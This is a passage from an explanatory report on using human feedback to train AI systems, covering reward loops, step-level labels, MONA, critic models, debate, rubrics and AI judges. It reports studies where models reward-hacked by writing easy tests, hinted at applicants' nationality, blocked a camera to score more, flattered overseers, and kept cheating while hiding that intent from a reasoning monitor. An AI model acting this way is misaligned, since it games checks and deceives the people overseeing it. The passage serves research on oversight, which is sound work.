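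The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model still went wrong. A reward model based on user conversations scored it higher than the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, but a second one based on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test with the public, a measure of how deeply people engaged with it fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. They could catch the problem because they also measured engagement, which the reward model didn't control, but a model that holds people's attention by misleading them would have passed that test.

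Neither report tested whether users ended up with false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, comes closer to testing this. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, their value judgements or their actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more often than to conversations in general. The thumbs-up rate was also above average when the user's view of reality had actually become distorted, but well below average when their value judgements or actions had.

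These are correlations, and the conversations may have differed in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if people can sometimes recognise that an assistant has led them to act against their own judgement. Someone whom a conversation has convinced of something false doesn't realise it, and so has no reason to give that conversation a thumbs-down.

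## What changes when feedback comes at every step

When raters judge each step of an assistant's work, they may catch errors it would have hidden from someone reading only its final message. But judging each step also gives the model more chances to earn a reward for something that only looks good, and a model that earns rewards throughout a task may learn to keep collecting them instead of finishing.

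Frequent feedback can make human judgement a safer or riskier reward signal. Much depends on whether training pushes the model to win approval for the step it has just taken or to maximize its total approval over the whole task.

### Finding the step that earned the score

Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which goes well half the time, and the final score is the number of steps that went well. Getting one step right adds one point, but luck on the other 99 typically moves the score by about five. A developer would need roughly 400 attempts before the measured effect of that step was likely to be as large as two standard errors, compared with about 36 attempts for a ten-step task. Someone who could judge the step directly might need to see it only once.

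Live feedback has a smaller version of the same problem, because people take time to react. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, put the delay at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before its trainer responded to one. They therefore applied each piece of feedback to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier, and gave some credit to the actions before that.

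### Training an agent live

Knox and Stone developed a method called TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues later extended to train the bowling agents that beat their trainers. A person watches the agent and presses one key to reward it (+1) or another to punish it (−1). TAMER learns to predict these responses, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

TAMER ignores any reward that might come later. Most reinforcement learning agents instead try to maximise a sum:

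value = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after that, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, a distant reward counts as much as one now. With γ = 0, which is TAMER's setting, only the next reward counts. The trainer therefore has to think ahead and punish a step now if it will cause trouble later.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that every earlier system trained on human reward had discounted the future more heavily than usual, and set out to explain why. Such heavy discounting seems to waste the agent's ability to plan.

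### Agents that go round in circles

Suppose someone is training a robot to walk along a path to a door. They give +1 for each of three good steps, and −1 when the robot then steps back to where it started. Each lap earns 3 − 1 = 2 points. A robot that adds up its rewards without discounting (γ = 1) can earn an unlimited total by repeating the lap forever, so it will never go through the door, however large the reward for doing so.

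Discounting helps only if it is heavy enough. Suppose going through the door earns 10 points and ends the task. With γ = 0.99, the walk to the door is worth about 13 points and endless circling is worth about 51. With γ = 0.9, the walk is worth 10 and circling about 6, so the robot finishes. A TAMER agent doesn't have this problem, because at each point it chooses the step that earns praise over the step that earns punishment.

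Trainers could avoid the loop by giving the backward step a reward of −3, which cancels all the praise for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell generalised this idea in 1999. They proved that extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best if each one equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, adjusted for discounting, because gains and losses then cancel around any loop.

People don't reward agents this way. Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game, but their trainers still gave them more reward than punishment.

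Knox and Stone then used the reward models learned from 19 of the car trainers to train new agents with different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit. With γ = 0.99, 18 models had the same result. But every model predicted that its trainer would give more total reward to the car that looked ahead and failed than to the one that considered only the next reward. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five went round in loops.

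The trainers in that experiment had been working with TAMER, and might have rewarded a far-sighted agent differently. So Knox and Stone had 42 other people train an agent to cross a grid, with the discount factor γ already set. The agents reached the goal less reliably as γ increased. At the end of training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. One trainer, whose agent had γ = 0.9, noticed that rewarding it did little and only punishment worked.

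A follow-up study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015), found a partial remedy. Previously, reaching the goal had ended the task, so the agent could receive no more praise. When the task continued after the goal, the loops became less of a problem and in some cases disappeared, and an agent could learn successfully while taking future rewards into account.

### Praise as a message

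People leave these loops in their feedback because they don't think of praise as a reward to be collected. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested this with a virtual dog that had to reach a house by following a path around a garden. In the first experiment, 39 people saw the dog make every possible move, one at a time, and chose a response to each on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1).

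The researchers added up each person's responses for a route that took the dog most of the way along the path and then back to the start through the garden. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.20. The participants couldn't all have assumed that dogs ignore later rewards, since 92% said a dog would accept two scoldings to get four rounds of praise.

Many people used treats and scolding to tell the dog whether each move was right. Another large group rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house. A dog that wanted as many treats as possible could then walk back and forth along the path to keep earning them. Only one participant gave feedback that would have worked on such a dog.

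In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. They gave less praise as the dog improved, but on the last day 24 of them still rewarded a full loop, with an average reward of 0.67. The dog moved the same way whatever feedback it received, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would stop rewarding a loop once the dog exploited it.

In one experiment from *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 180 people each trained a virtual dog that either treated feedback as a message about which actions were right or tried to maximise its rewards. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the first kind reliably learned to go into the house, because the reward-maximising dogs kept collecting praise outside. Their trainers did not respond by praising them less. The dogs that planned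 ahead, and so exploited praise most effectively, received slightly more of it.

The task was possible, since a simulated trainer that gave rewards only for reaching the house could teach every kind of dog. The participants didn't find that strategy in ten simulated days, even though their bonus depended on the result. A developer therefore shouldn't expect ordinary users to work out how a system learns and adjust their feedback to suit it.

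### Better or worse than usual

The fading praise in the second dog experiment points to another difference between human feedback and an ordinary reward. People tend to praise an improvement and then stop once they expect it, whereas an ordinary reward, such as a thermostat's for reaching the right temperature, stays the same over time.

MacGlashan and colleagues found that people, on average, rewarded or punished a virtual dog for the same step depending on how it had behaved before. They told people that the dog was already bad, alright or good at reaching a goal without crossing some green squares, and showed it behaving that way twice. On the third attempt, every dog took the same alright route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright,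 and −10.8 if it had been good.

They built a training method called COACH on this pattern. It treats feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the agent usually does

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. If the agent almost always takes the worst one, the middle one has an advantage of about +3 and should earn praise. Once the agent usually takes the middle one, its advantage is about zero and the praise should stop. Once the agent has learned to take the best one, the middle one has an advantage of about −3 and should earn a punishment. COACH makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the size of the feedback, and makes no change when there is no feedback.

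TAMER works badly when trainers praise less over time, because it treats each response as a new estimate of how good the action is. MacGlashan and colleagues first gave a robot many quick rewards for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once, and it drove off. That single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving. With COACH, any reward for staying still would have made the robot more likely to do so.

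COACH learned five behaviours on this robot in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the researchers and used techniques that suited COACH.

COACH can also go wrong if the trainer means something else by the numbers. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared three possible meanings: how good the immediate result was, whether the action was correct, and whether it was better than usual. They found that the original COACH could settle on poor behaviour under the first two, because it weighted distant feedback as heavily as immediate feedback even when the task required discounting. Their corrected version worked with all three. TAMER did badly when the numbers described only immediate results, because neither the trainer nor the agent then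 took later results into account. The tests used simulated trainers who were perfectly consistent, unlike the people in the dog experiments.

RLHF avoids much of this difficulty by asking raters to compare two responses, which gives them a fixed point of reference that thumbs-up ratings lack. Someone who has used a good assistant for a year may stop giving a thumbs-up to answers that would have impressed them at first, and a developer could mistake this for a decline in quality.

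### Labels on steps and phrases

People can't give feedback on every word a language model writes, but they can label parts of a finished response. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer alone. On primary-school mathematics problems, both kinds led to similar numbers of wrong answers, and feedback on the answer needed far fewer labels. Among solutions that reached the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% for the previous best system to 3.4% for theirs, but achieving that lower rate required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them.

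Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected far more labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked steps as correct, incorrect or neutral in about 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems, producing 800,000 labels. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right, then used each to choose among many attempts at the same problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the other model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

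The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the step labels may not explain the whole gap. The study also used the reward models only to choose between solutions and didn't train a policy against them. In training, how a developer combines the step scores matters a great deal. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so an extra step could never raise a solution's score. If a developer adds the scores, a model can earn more reward by writing extra steps that are easy to get right, much as the dog earned more by walking back and forth. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributed reward hacking with step-level rewards to this summing, and proposed using the lowest of the remaining step scores instead.

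Labels on parts of a response can also help outside mathematics. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark where long answers went wrong. The researchers trained one reward model to detect irrelevant or repetitive phrases, a second to detect factual errors in each sentence, and a third to judge whether the whole answer left anything out. With 2,853 training examples, this method produced better answers than training on overall preferences, according to both automatic measures and human evaluators. The researchers could also make answers shorter by giving more weight to relevance, or longer by giving more weight to completeness.

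The best argument for dense human feedback on ordinary assistant answers is probably that it makes raters look for factual errors. Hosking and colleagues found that these errors barely lowered raters' overall scores. A rater who has to look for false sentences can't let a pleasant tone make up for them in the same way, though they can still miss a false sentence that sounds confident.

Step labels have since become less central to training models to reason. In its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found steps in general reasoning hard to define and hard to check. Automatic labels weren't reliable enough, human labels were too slow to collect at scale, and a learned reward for steps led to reward hacking. DeepSeek relied mostly on checking final answers instead.

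### Spreading one score over a response

Developers can also make rewards dense without collecting more labels. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) started with an ordinary reward model. When such a model scores a response, it uses a calculation called attention to give some words more weight than others. The researchers divided the score among the words in proportion to these weights.

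If a four-sentence reply scores 2 points and its sentences receive 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% of the attention, they earn 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2 points. The total is still 2, so the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the old ones. Chan and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable with the new rewards.

For the same reason, the method can't correct the raters' mistakes. If they preferred a reply that agreed with a false belief, that reply still has the higher total, and training may reach it sooner. The shares can also mislead. If the third sentence in the example contains a serious error that held the score down to 2, that sentence could receive the most attention and therefore the most credit.

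Zhang describes a more careful way of dividing the score, based on the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is how much each part adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose sentence A alone scores 1, sentence B alone scores 0, and the two together score 3. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2. B adds 0 or 2, for an average of 1. This gives a fairer account of how much each part contributed, but the reward model's scores are still the only source of information.

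*S2T-RLHF* argues that a noisy score for a whole response becomes less reliable when a developer spreads it over single words, because people judge claims and sentences, not words. Its method first divides the score among sentences by rewriting each one in different ways and measuring how the score changes. It then divides each sentence's share among its words.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains the reward model to predict the final score at every word. When shown the first half of two responses, an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the better one 51% of the time, while Nikulkov's version did so 85% of the time. In one example, a response listed the Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The predicted score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered as the later numbers were right.

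Nikulkov also used ProcessBench to test how well such models find mistakes in mathematical reasoning when trained only on whether the final answer was right. In this test, a model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there isn't one.

| Method | Model size | What the labels covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' method | 8 billion parameters | Whole response | 24.7 |
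| Nikulkov's method | 8 billion parameters | Whole response | 44.9 |
| Qwen's process reward model | 72 billion parameters | Each step | 78.3 |

The third model is nine times larger, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of its lead came from step labels. Qwen's developers also produced those labels automatically, using a language model's verdicts and checks on how often a solution could still be completed correctly from a given step. The table suggests that better methods can get much more out of an overall score than the methods Chan and colleagues used. But mathematics has right answers to learn from, whereas on a question about a quarrel with a friend, a model trained the same way would learn to predict, sentence by sentence, what raters would like.

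### Taking away the reward for long schemes

One argument for judging each step concerns safety rather than learning speed. An agent rewarded for its final result has a reason to find any sequence of actions that produces it, including one that nobody would have approved in advance. If the agent is rewarded only when a person approves of each step, a long scheme has to look good to that person at every stage. Lightman and colleagues made a version of this argument for process supervision, the usual name for training on feedback about steps. They thought it would encourage models to follow reasoning that people endorse, while rewarding outcomes could encourage reasoning that people would reject.

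An agent that is judged at every step but still adds up its rewards could take a slightly less popular step now to make its overseer easier to please later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) removed this incentive with a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer scores each step by how well they expect it to turn out. Training then adjusts that step using only its own score and immediate reward, so nothing that happens later can affect it. Like TAMER, MONA relies on the overseer to look ahead.

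In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program, and earned a reward if the program passed the tests. Suppose 60% of its programs pass a thorough set of tests and 95% pass an easy set. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards the choice of tests when the program later passes, so the model learns to write easy ones. With MONA, the overseer scores the tests before any program exists, perhaps giving 8 out of 10 to the thorough set and 3 to the easy set. The program's later result doesn't affect how the model learns to write tests.

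The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiment's results. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

In a second experiment, a model wrote a review of a loan application and then made a decision based on it. The rewards came from biased past decisions, so the model could earn more reward by hinting at the applicant's nationality in the review. In a third experiment, a simulated agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. The agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing several others into the hole. Ordinary training produced both behaviours, while MONA largely prevented them.

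MONA did this without anyone having to notice the cheating. This matters for human judgement because the main worry about long tasks is that people won't understand what the agent is doing, and an overseer doesn't need to detect a scheme that the agent has no reason to attempt. However, language models and computer programs acted as the overseer in these experiments, so the results don't show how well people would score steps in advance.

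The overseer also has to give the score before seeing the result, which makes it what Silver and Sutton call a prejudgement. An overseer who waits to see whether the program passes, and then approves the tests that led to it, restores the incentive that MONA removes. Silver and Sutton want people to judge after the consequences so that an agent can discover things people don't expect. Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent such discoveries, so they have people judge beforehand.

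Ordinary RLHF already has much of this protection for short exchanges. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies earns no extra reward for making a user easier to please three messages later. It can earn that reward when the developer rewards the outcome of a whole conversation or a day-long agent task. But MONA does not prevent tricks that work within a single step, so a model will still learn to flatter an overseer who approves of flattery.

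### What the protection costs

An agent that needs approval for each step can take only steps whose value someone recognises in advance, which is a stricter form of the limit that Silver and Sutton describe. Knox and Stone identified the same limit in TAMER. An agent that looks ahead can find a better route than its trainer knows, or another way to the goal if someone blocks the usual one. An agent that follows immediate approval has learned which action the trainer wants at each point, but not the goal those actions serve.

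How much this matters depends on the task. An assistant that books travel or edits a report rarely needs to take a step its user couldn't understand, and people would often prefer that it didn't. An agent looking for a new proof or a new material may need to take many such steps, and a promising one can look like a mistake until much later.

Step-by-step approval also needs many more judgements. If an agent takes 500 steps and a person spends 30 seconds on each, judging one task takes more than four hours. Developers would train a reward model on a sample of these judgements. Lightman and colleagues got about 2.6 times as much out of each label by choosing which solutions people should check. They concentrated on convincing solutions that reached the wrong answer, which they could identify with an answer key. A developer without an answer key can't easily tell which work most needs checking.

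Small error rates also add up. If raters wrongly reject 2% of good steps, a sound 50-step piece of work has about a 64% chance of at least one rejection. A method that multiplies the step scores or uses the lowest one would then give the whole work a low score. Adding the scores reduces the effect of such mistakes, but it rewards padding again.

The guarantee that extra rewards can't change the best behaviour covers only a fixed measure of progress. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that both the learner and the feedback now tend to change during training. It is normal for a trainer to praise a step in the first week and stop praising it by the third, but the guarantee doesn't cover this.

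The most serious problem is that the model may learn to write steps that look right. A person can see only the reasoning that the model writes down, which may not be what led to its answer. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often revealed this in its reasoning. They penalised the model whenever a second model detected an intention to cheat in that reasoning. After enough of this training, the first model still cheated frequently, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

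The reader in that experiment was an AI, and the model was also rewarded for passing the tests, so it had a strong incentive to keep cheating. MONA would have removed that incentive only for cheating that needed several steps. The result is still evidence against rewarding a model for written reasoning that a reader approves of while also rewarding the outcome. After the training, a person could no longer have caught the model by reading its written reasoning and would have had to check the code.

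## Whether assistance keeps human judgement usable as AI improves

When a model's written reasoning no longer reveals that it is cheating, someone has to check its code, and another model could help. People would still decide what counts as good work, but they wouldn't have to spot every fault themselves. This kind of help is a middle position between defending human judgement as it is and replacing it with measured consequences. The underlying problem is how to reward the right behaviour when people can't efficiently judge it themselves, which the UK AI Security Institute calls scalable oversight in *Reward Model Benchmarking for Scalable Oversight*.

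Developers have tried giving raters an AI assistant, having experts write criteria for a model to apply, and training a model to judge as people would.

### Critics that help the rater

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to point out faults in summaries. Raters who read these critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. But the models could sometimes tell a good summary from a bad one without naming the fault, so the critiques didn't show raters everything the models could detect.

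OpenAI later applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had just found it. The researchers used these examples to train the critic with RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless.

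CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer false ones. Their job had changed from finding errors to checking reports of errors, which is much easier when a critique names a line of code they can run.

A rater who reads only criticism may mark down a good answer, so helping raters find more flaws doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. People may also accept a machine's opinion just because it comes with reasons. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

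*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, helps explain when assistance raises accuracy and when it mostly raises confidence. Raters were more accurate when they had an AI assistant to help them check facts in AI answers. But they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, confidence and an explanation. Their trust was better placed when it showed only search results and evidence.

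Raters who always accept an assistant's verdicts are only as accurate as the assistant alone. If the assistant is right 85% of the time, raters who check the evidence themselves and catch a third of its mistakes, without rejecting any of its correct verdicts, will be right 90% of the time.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers in front of a rater, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long passages that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. A tool marked quotations that came from the passage. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without a debate to read. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

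Wen and colleagues used passages from the same collection, and their judges accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. Those judges read an argument for only one side, and no opponent could point out invented quotations. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but together they suggest that persuasive skill misleads judges less when an equally skilled opponent can reply.

Debate doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment with arguments written by people, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that even two rounds of debate didn't help judges answer hard reading questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges. These judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But they did clearly better with debate than alone only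 when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate may therefore help largely by passing on facts rather than by helping a weaker judge follow a difficult argument.

Some evidence suggests that debate improves people's calibration as well as their accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Those who read a debate were 4% to 10% more accurate than those who heard from a single AI adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

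The gap between judge and debaters will probably widen as models improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often an AI overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher on Elo, the scale used in chess. With that gap, the stronger side would normally win about ten games for each one it lost. The overseer succeeded 52% of the time in debate but only 10% when it had to find a backdoor hidden in code. These games were between AI models, so the percentages don't carry over to human raters, but they suggest that oversight gets harder at very different rates on different tasks.

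All these experiments need questions with right answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't count the judges' mistakes. Someone asking whether to apologise to a friend could still learn from two opposing arguments, but no quotation would settle which argument should win.

### Writing the standard down

Experts can't read every response a model writes in training, but they can write a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric, and have a model grade responses against it. The grading model then has to answer narrow questions, such as whether a response mentions a particular risk, instead of judging the response's overall quality.

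OpenAI's health test works this way. In *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points:

score = points from the criteria a response meets / total of all the positive points

Suppose someone tells an assistant that they have taken a double dose of a medicine. An expert might write these criteria:

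| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call a doctor or poison line | +10 |
| Asks which medicine, how much and when | +5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 |
| Suggests making oneself vomit | −8 |

The positive points add up to 18. A plain reply that only tells the user to call a poison line scores 13/18, or 72%. A reply that meets all four criteria, including the dangerous suggestion at −8, scores (18 − 8)/18, or 56%. If the expert had weighted the dangerous suggestion at −4, that reply would have scored 78% and beaten the plain one. The weights therefore include the expert's judgement of how much harm matters, and training will apply that judgement to every response.

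Physicians often disagreed even about single criteria. When several of them checked the same criterion, they agreed on roughly 55% to 75% of judgements, depending on the type of conversation. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used as the grader, was about as reliable as another physician. In five of the seven themes, it matched physicians' judgements better than the average physician did. Its overall F1 score, which combines the share of its positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives it found, was 0.71 out of 1.

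Narrow questions seem to help experts agree. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts assessed AI answers to 413 European executive decisions, drawn from cases the experts had worked on. Two experts judged each answer. Their scores had a correlation of 0.52 when they used a checklist written for that question, and 0.29 when they rated general qualities such as reasoning and communication.

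Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores as a training signal in *Rubrics as Rewards*. A strong model wrote the rubrics with the help of reference answers, and another model used them to score a smaller model's answers during training. On HealthBench, the best version scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained on an AI judge's single overall rating. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so this is good evidence that training on rubrics helps a model meet rubric criteria, but weaker evidence that patients would be better off.

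A rubric can penalise only what its writers thought of. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes models that learned to begin by complimenting the user's question, or to praise their own answer. The researchers noticed both habits and added rules against them. A policy under strong optimisation pressure can also collect points by mentioning everything a rubric might list. The person with the double dose would then have to read a long answer when they needed a phone number.

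### AI judges in place of raters

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced human labels of harmfulness with a short list of written principles. A model used the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then to choose the less harmful answer in each of many pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices, while still using people's choices for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels alone, at a similar level of helpfulness.

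*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) then compared AI and human feedback by training one summarising model on each. Raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a model trained only by imitation 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. When raters compared the two feedback-trained models' summaries directly, they had no preference. An AI model can apparently do much of the judging for work that ordinary raters can judge.

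Whether an AI model can stand in for experts is a harder question, but there is a strong incentive to try because expert assessment is slow. Arnal and colleagues' whole study took more than 4,000 hours, and assessing six answers to one of the executive questions took about five hours. At that rate, one expert would need about 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work, to judge one answer to each of the 31,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' final training stage.

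Arnal and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is still unmatched on this kind of task, but in their own data the AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Two experts ranking the same answers had a τ of 0.34, which means they put about 67% of pairs in the same order. The AI judge had a τ of 0.47 with individual experts, or about 74% of pairs. It also put the six models in the same overall order as the experts did.

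Arnal and colleagues call it wrong-headed to conclude that the AI judge represents the average expert better than one expert does. They attribute its higher agreement to its exaggerating the differences between models. On a five-point scale, it gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. But τ depends only on order, so exaggerating the differences can't raise it. The judge may have been less erratic than a single expert, as an average of many experts would be. It may also have relied on some general quality that strong models share, such as polish, and missed what made a particular answer good or bad. The study used only one AI judge and doesn't settle which explanation is right.

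The exaggeration would still matter in training, where the size of a gap affects the result. The judge's scores for the six models spanned 1.82 points, and the experts' spanned 1.10. If the judge also stretched the gaps between responses by this ratio, using its scores as a reward would be like raising β by about two-thirds.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. Most of them work for Forum AI, which builds AI judges of this kind. They asked senior experts how they assess AI answers on the news, and turned the interviews into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label examples, and the team adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced those labels. On new examples, the judge's F1 score was 0.81 for classifying sources, 0.97 for identifying state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for deciding whether an answer was neutral.

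The expert standards appear to have made a large difference. When the team asked two AI coding agents to devise their own way of rating sources, the agents were much worse than the judge built on expert standards at identifying sources that experts considered bad (kappas of 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79). The comparison was lopsided, though, because the agents had only a brief task description and no labelled examples. It can't show how much of the gain came from the experts' reasoning and how much from adjusting the judge against the experts' labels.

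Classifying a source is also easier than judging an answer. When the judge rated the sourcing in a whole response, its correlation with experts' views fell to 0.37. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets. A senior expert or a vote settled disagreements, so the judge learned a single verdict even where the experts had good reasons to differ.

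Agreement can be higher still when the judge has the right answer in front of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on obscure facts about which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the answers against a list of the accounts that sources supported. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators 90% to 93% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.81. But when the same model had to answer the questions from memory, it gave all the accounts only 45% of the time, so its success as a judge doesn't show that it could have judged the answers without the list.

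### Judging research proposals

AI safety research is a hard test for all these methods, because nobody has a list of right answers and developers increasingly want AI to do the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether models could predict which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it individually, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

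The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and rated the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the proposal the first researcher rated higher 60% of the time, and the other models did no better than chance. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only just distinguishable from guessing.

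Some of the models' mistakes would be faults by any standard. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models, but the models often used them to work out which techniques particular researchers liked. A reward model trained on the same data might well learn the same shortcut.

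The human standard was also unreliable. The table shows how often researchers agreed with those outside their discussion about which of two proposals for the same question they preferred.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement rose only among strongly confident researchers, a result based on just 65 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues found much higher agreement after discussion, but they measured it between the people who had talked to each other, who can persuade each other without moving closer to a third person's view.

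Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement, which gives a rough idea of what assistance could do. About 32% of disagreements arose because someone misread a proposal, found its text confusing or didn't know about earlier work. An AI assistant could help with all of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Researchers could often settle these only by running the experiment. The researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and practicality in 21% of disagreements. An assistant can't settle these by supplying information, because the researchers want different things from a proposal.

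The comparison between 60% and 77% isn't entirely even, because the researchers discussed the proposals and revised their scores, while each model judged alone. More time to reason helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models.

A deeper problem is that the test counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the experts. One alternative is to check models' predictions against what later happened. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six somewhat older models whether particular advances would happen by a given date. The models were right only about half the time.

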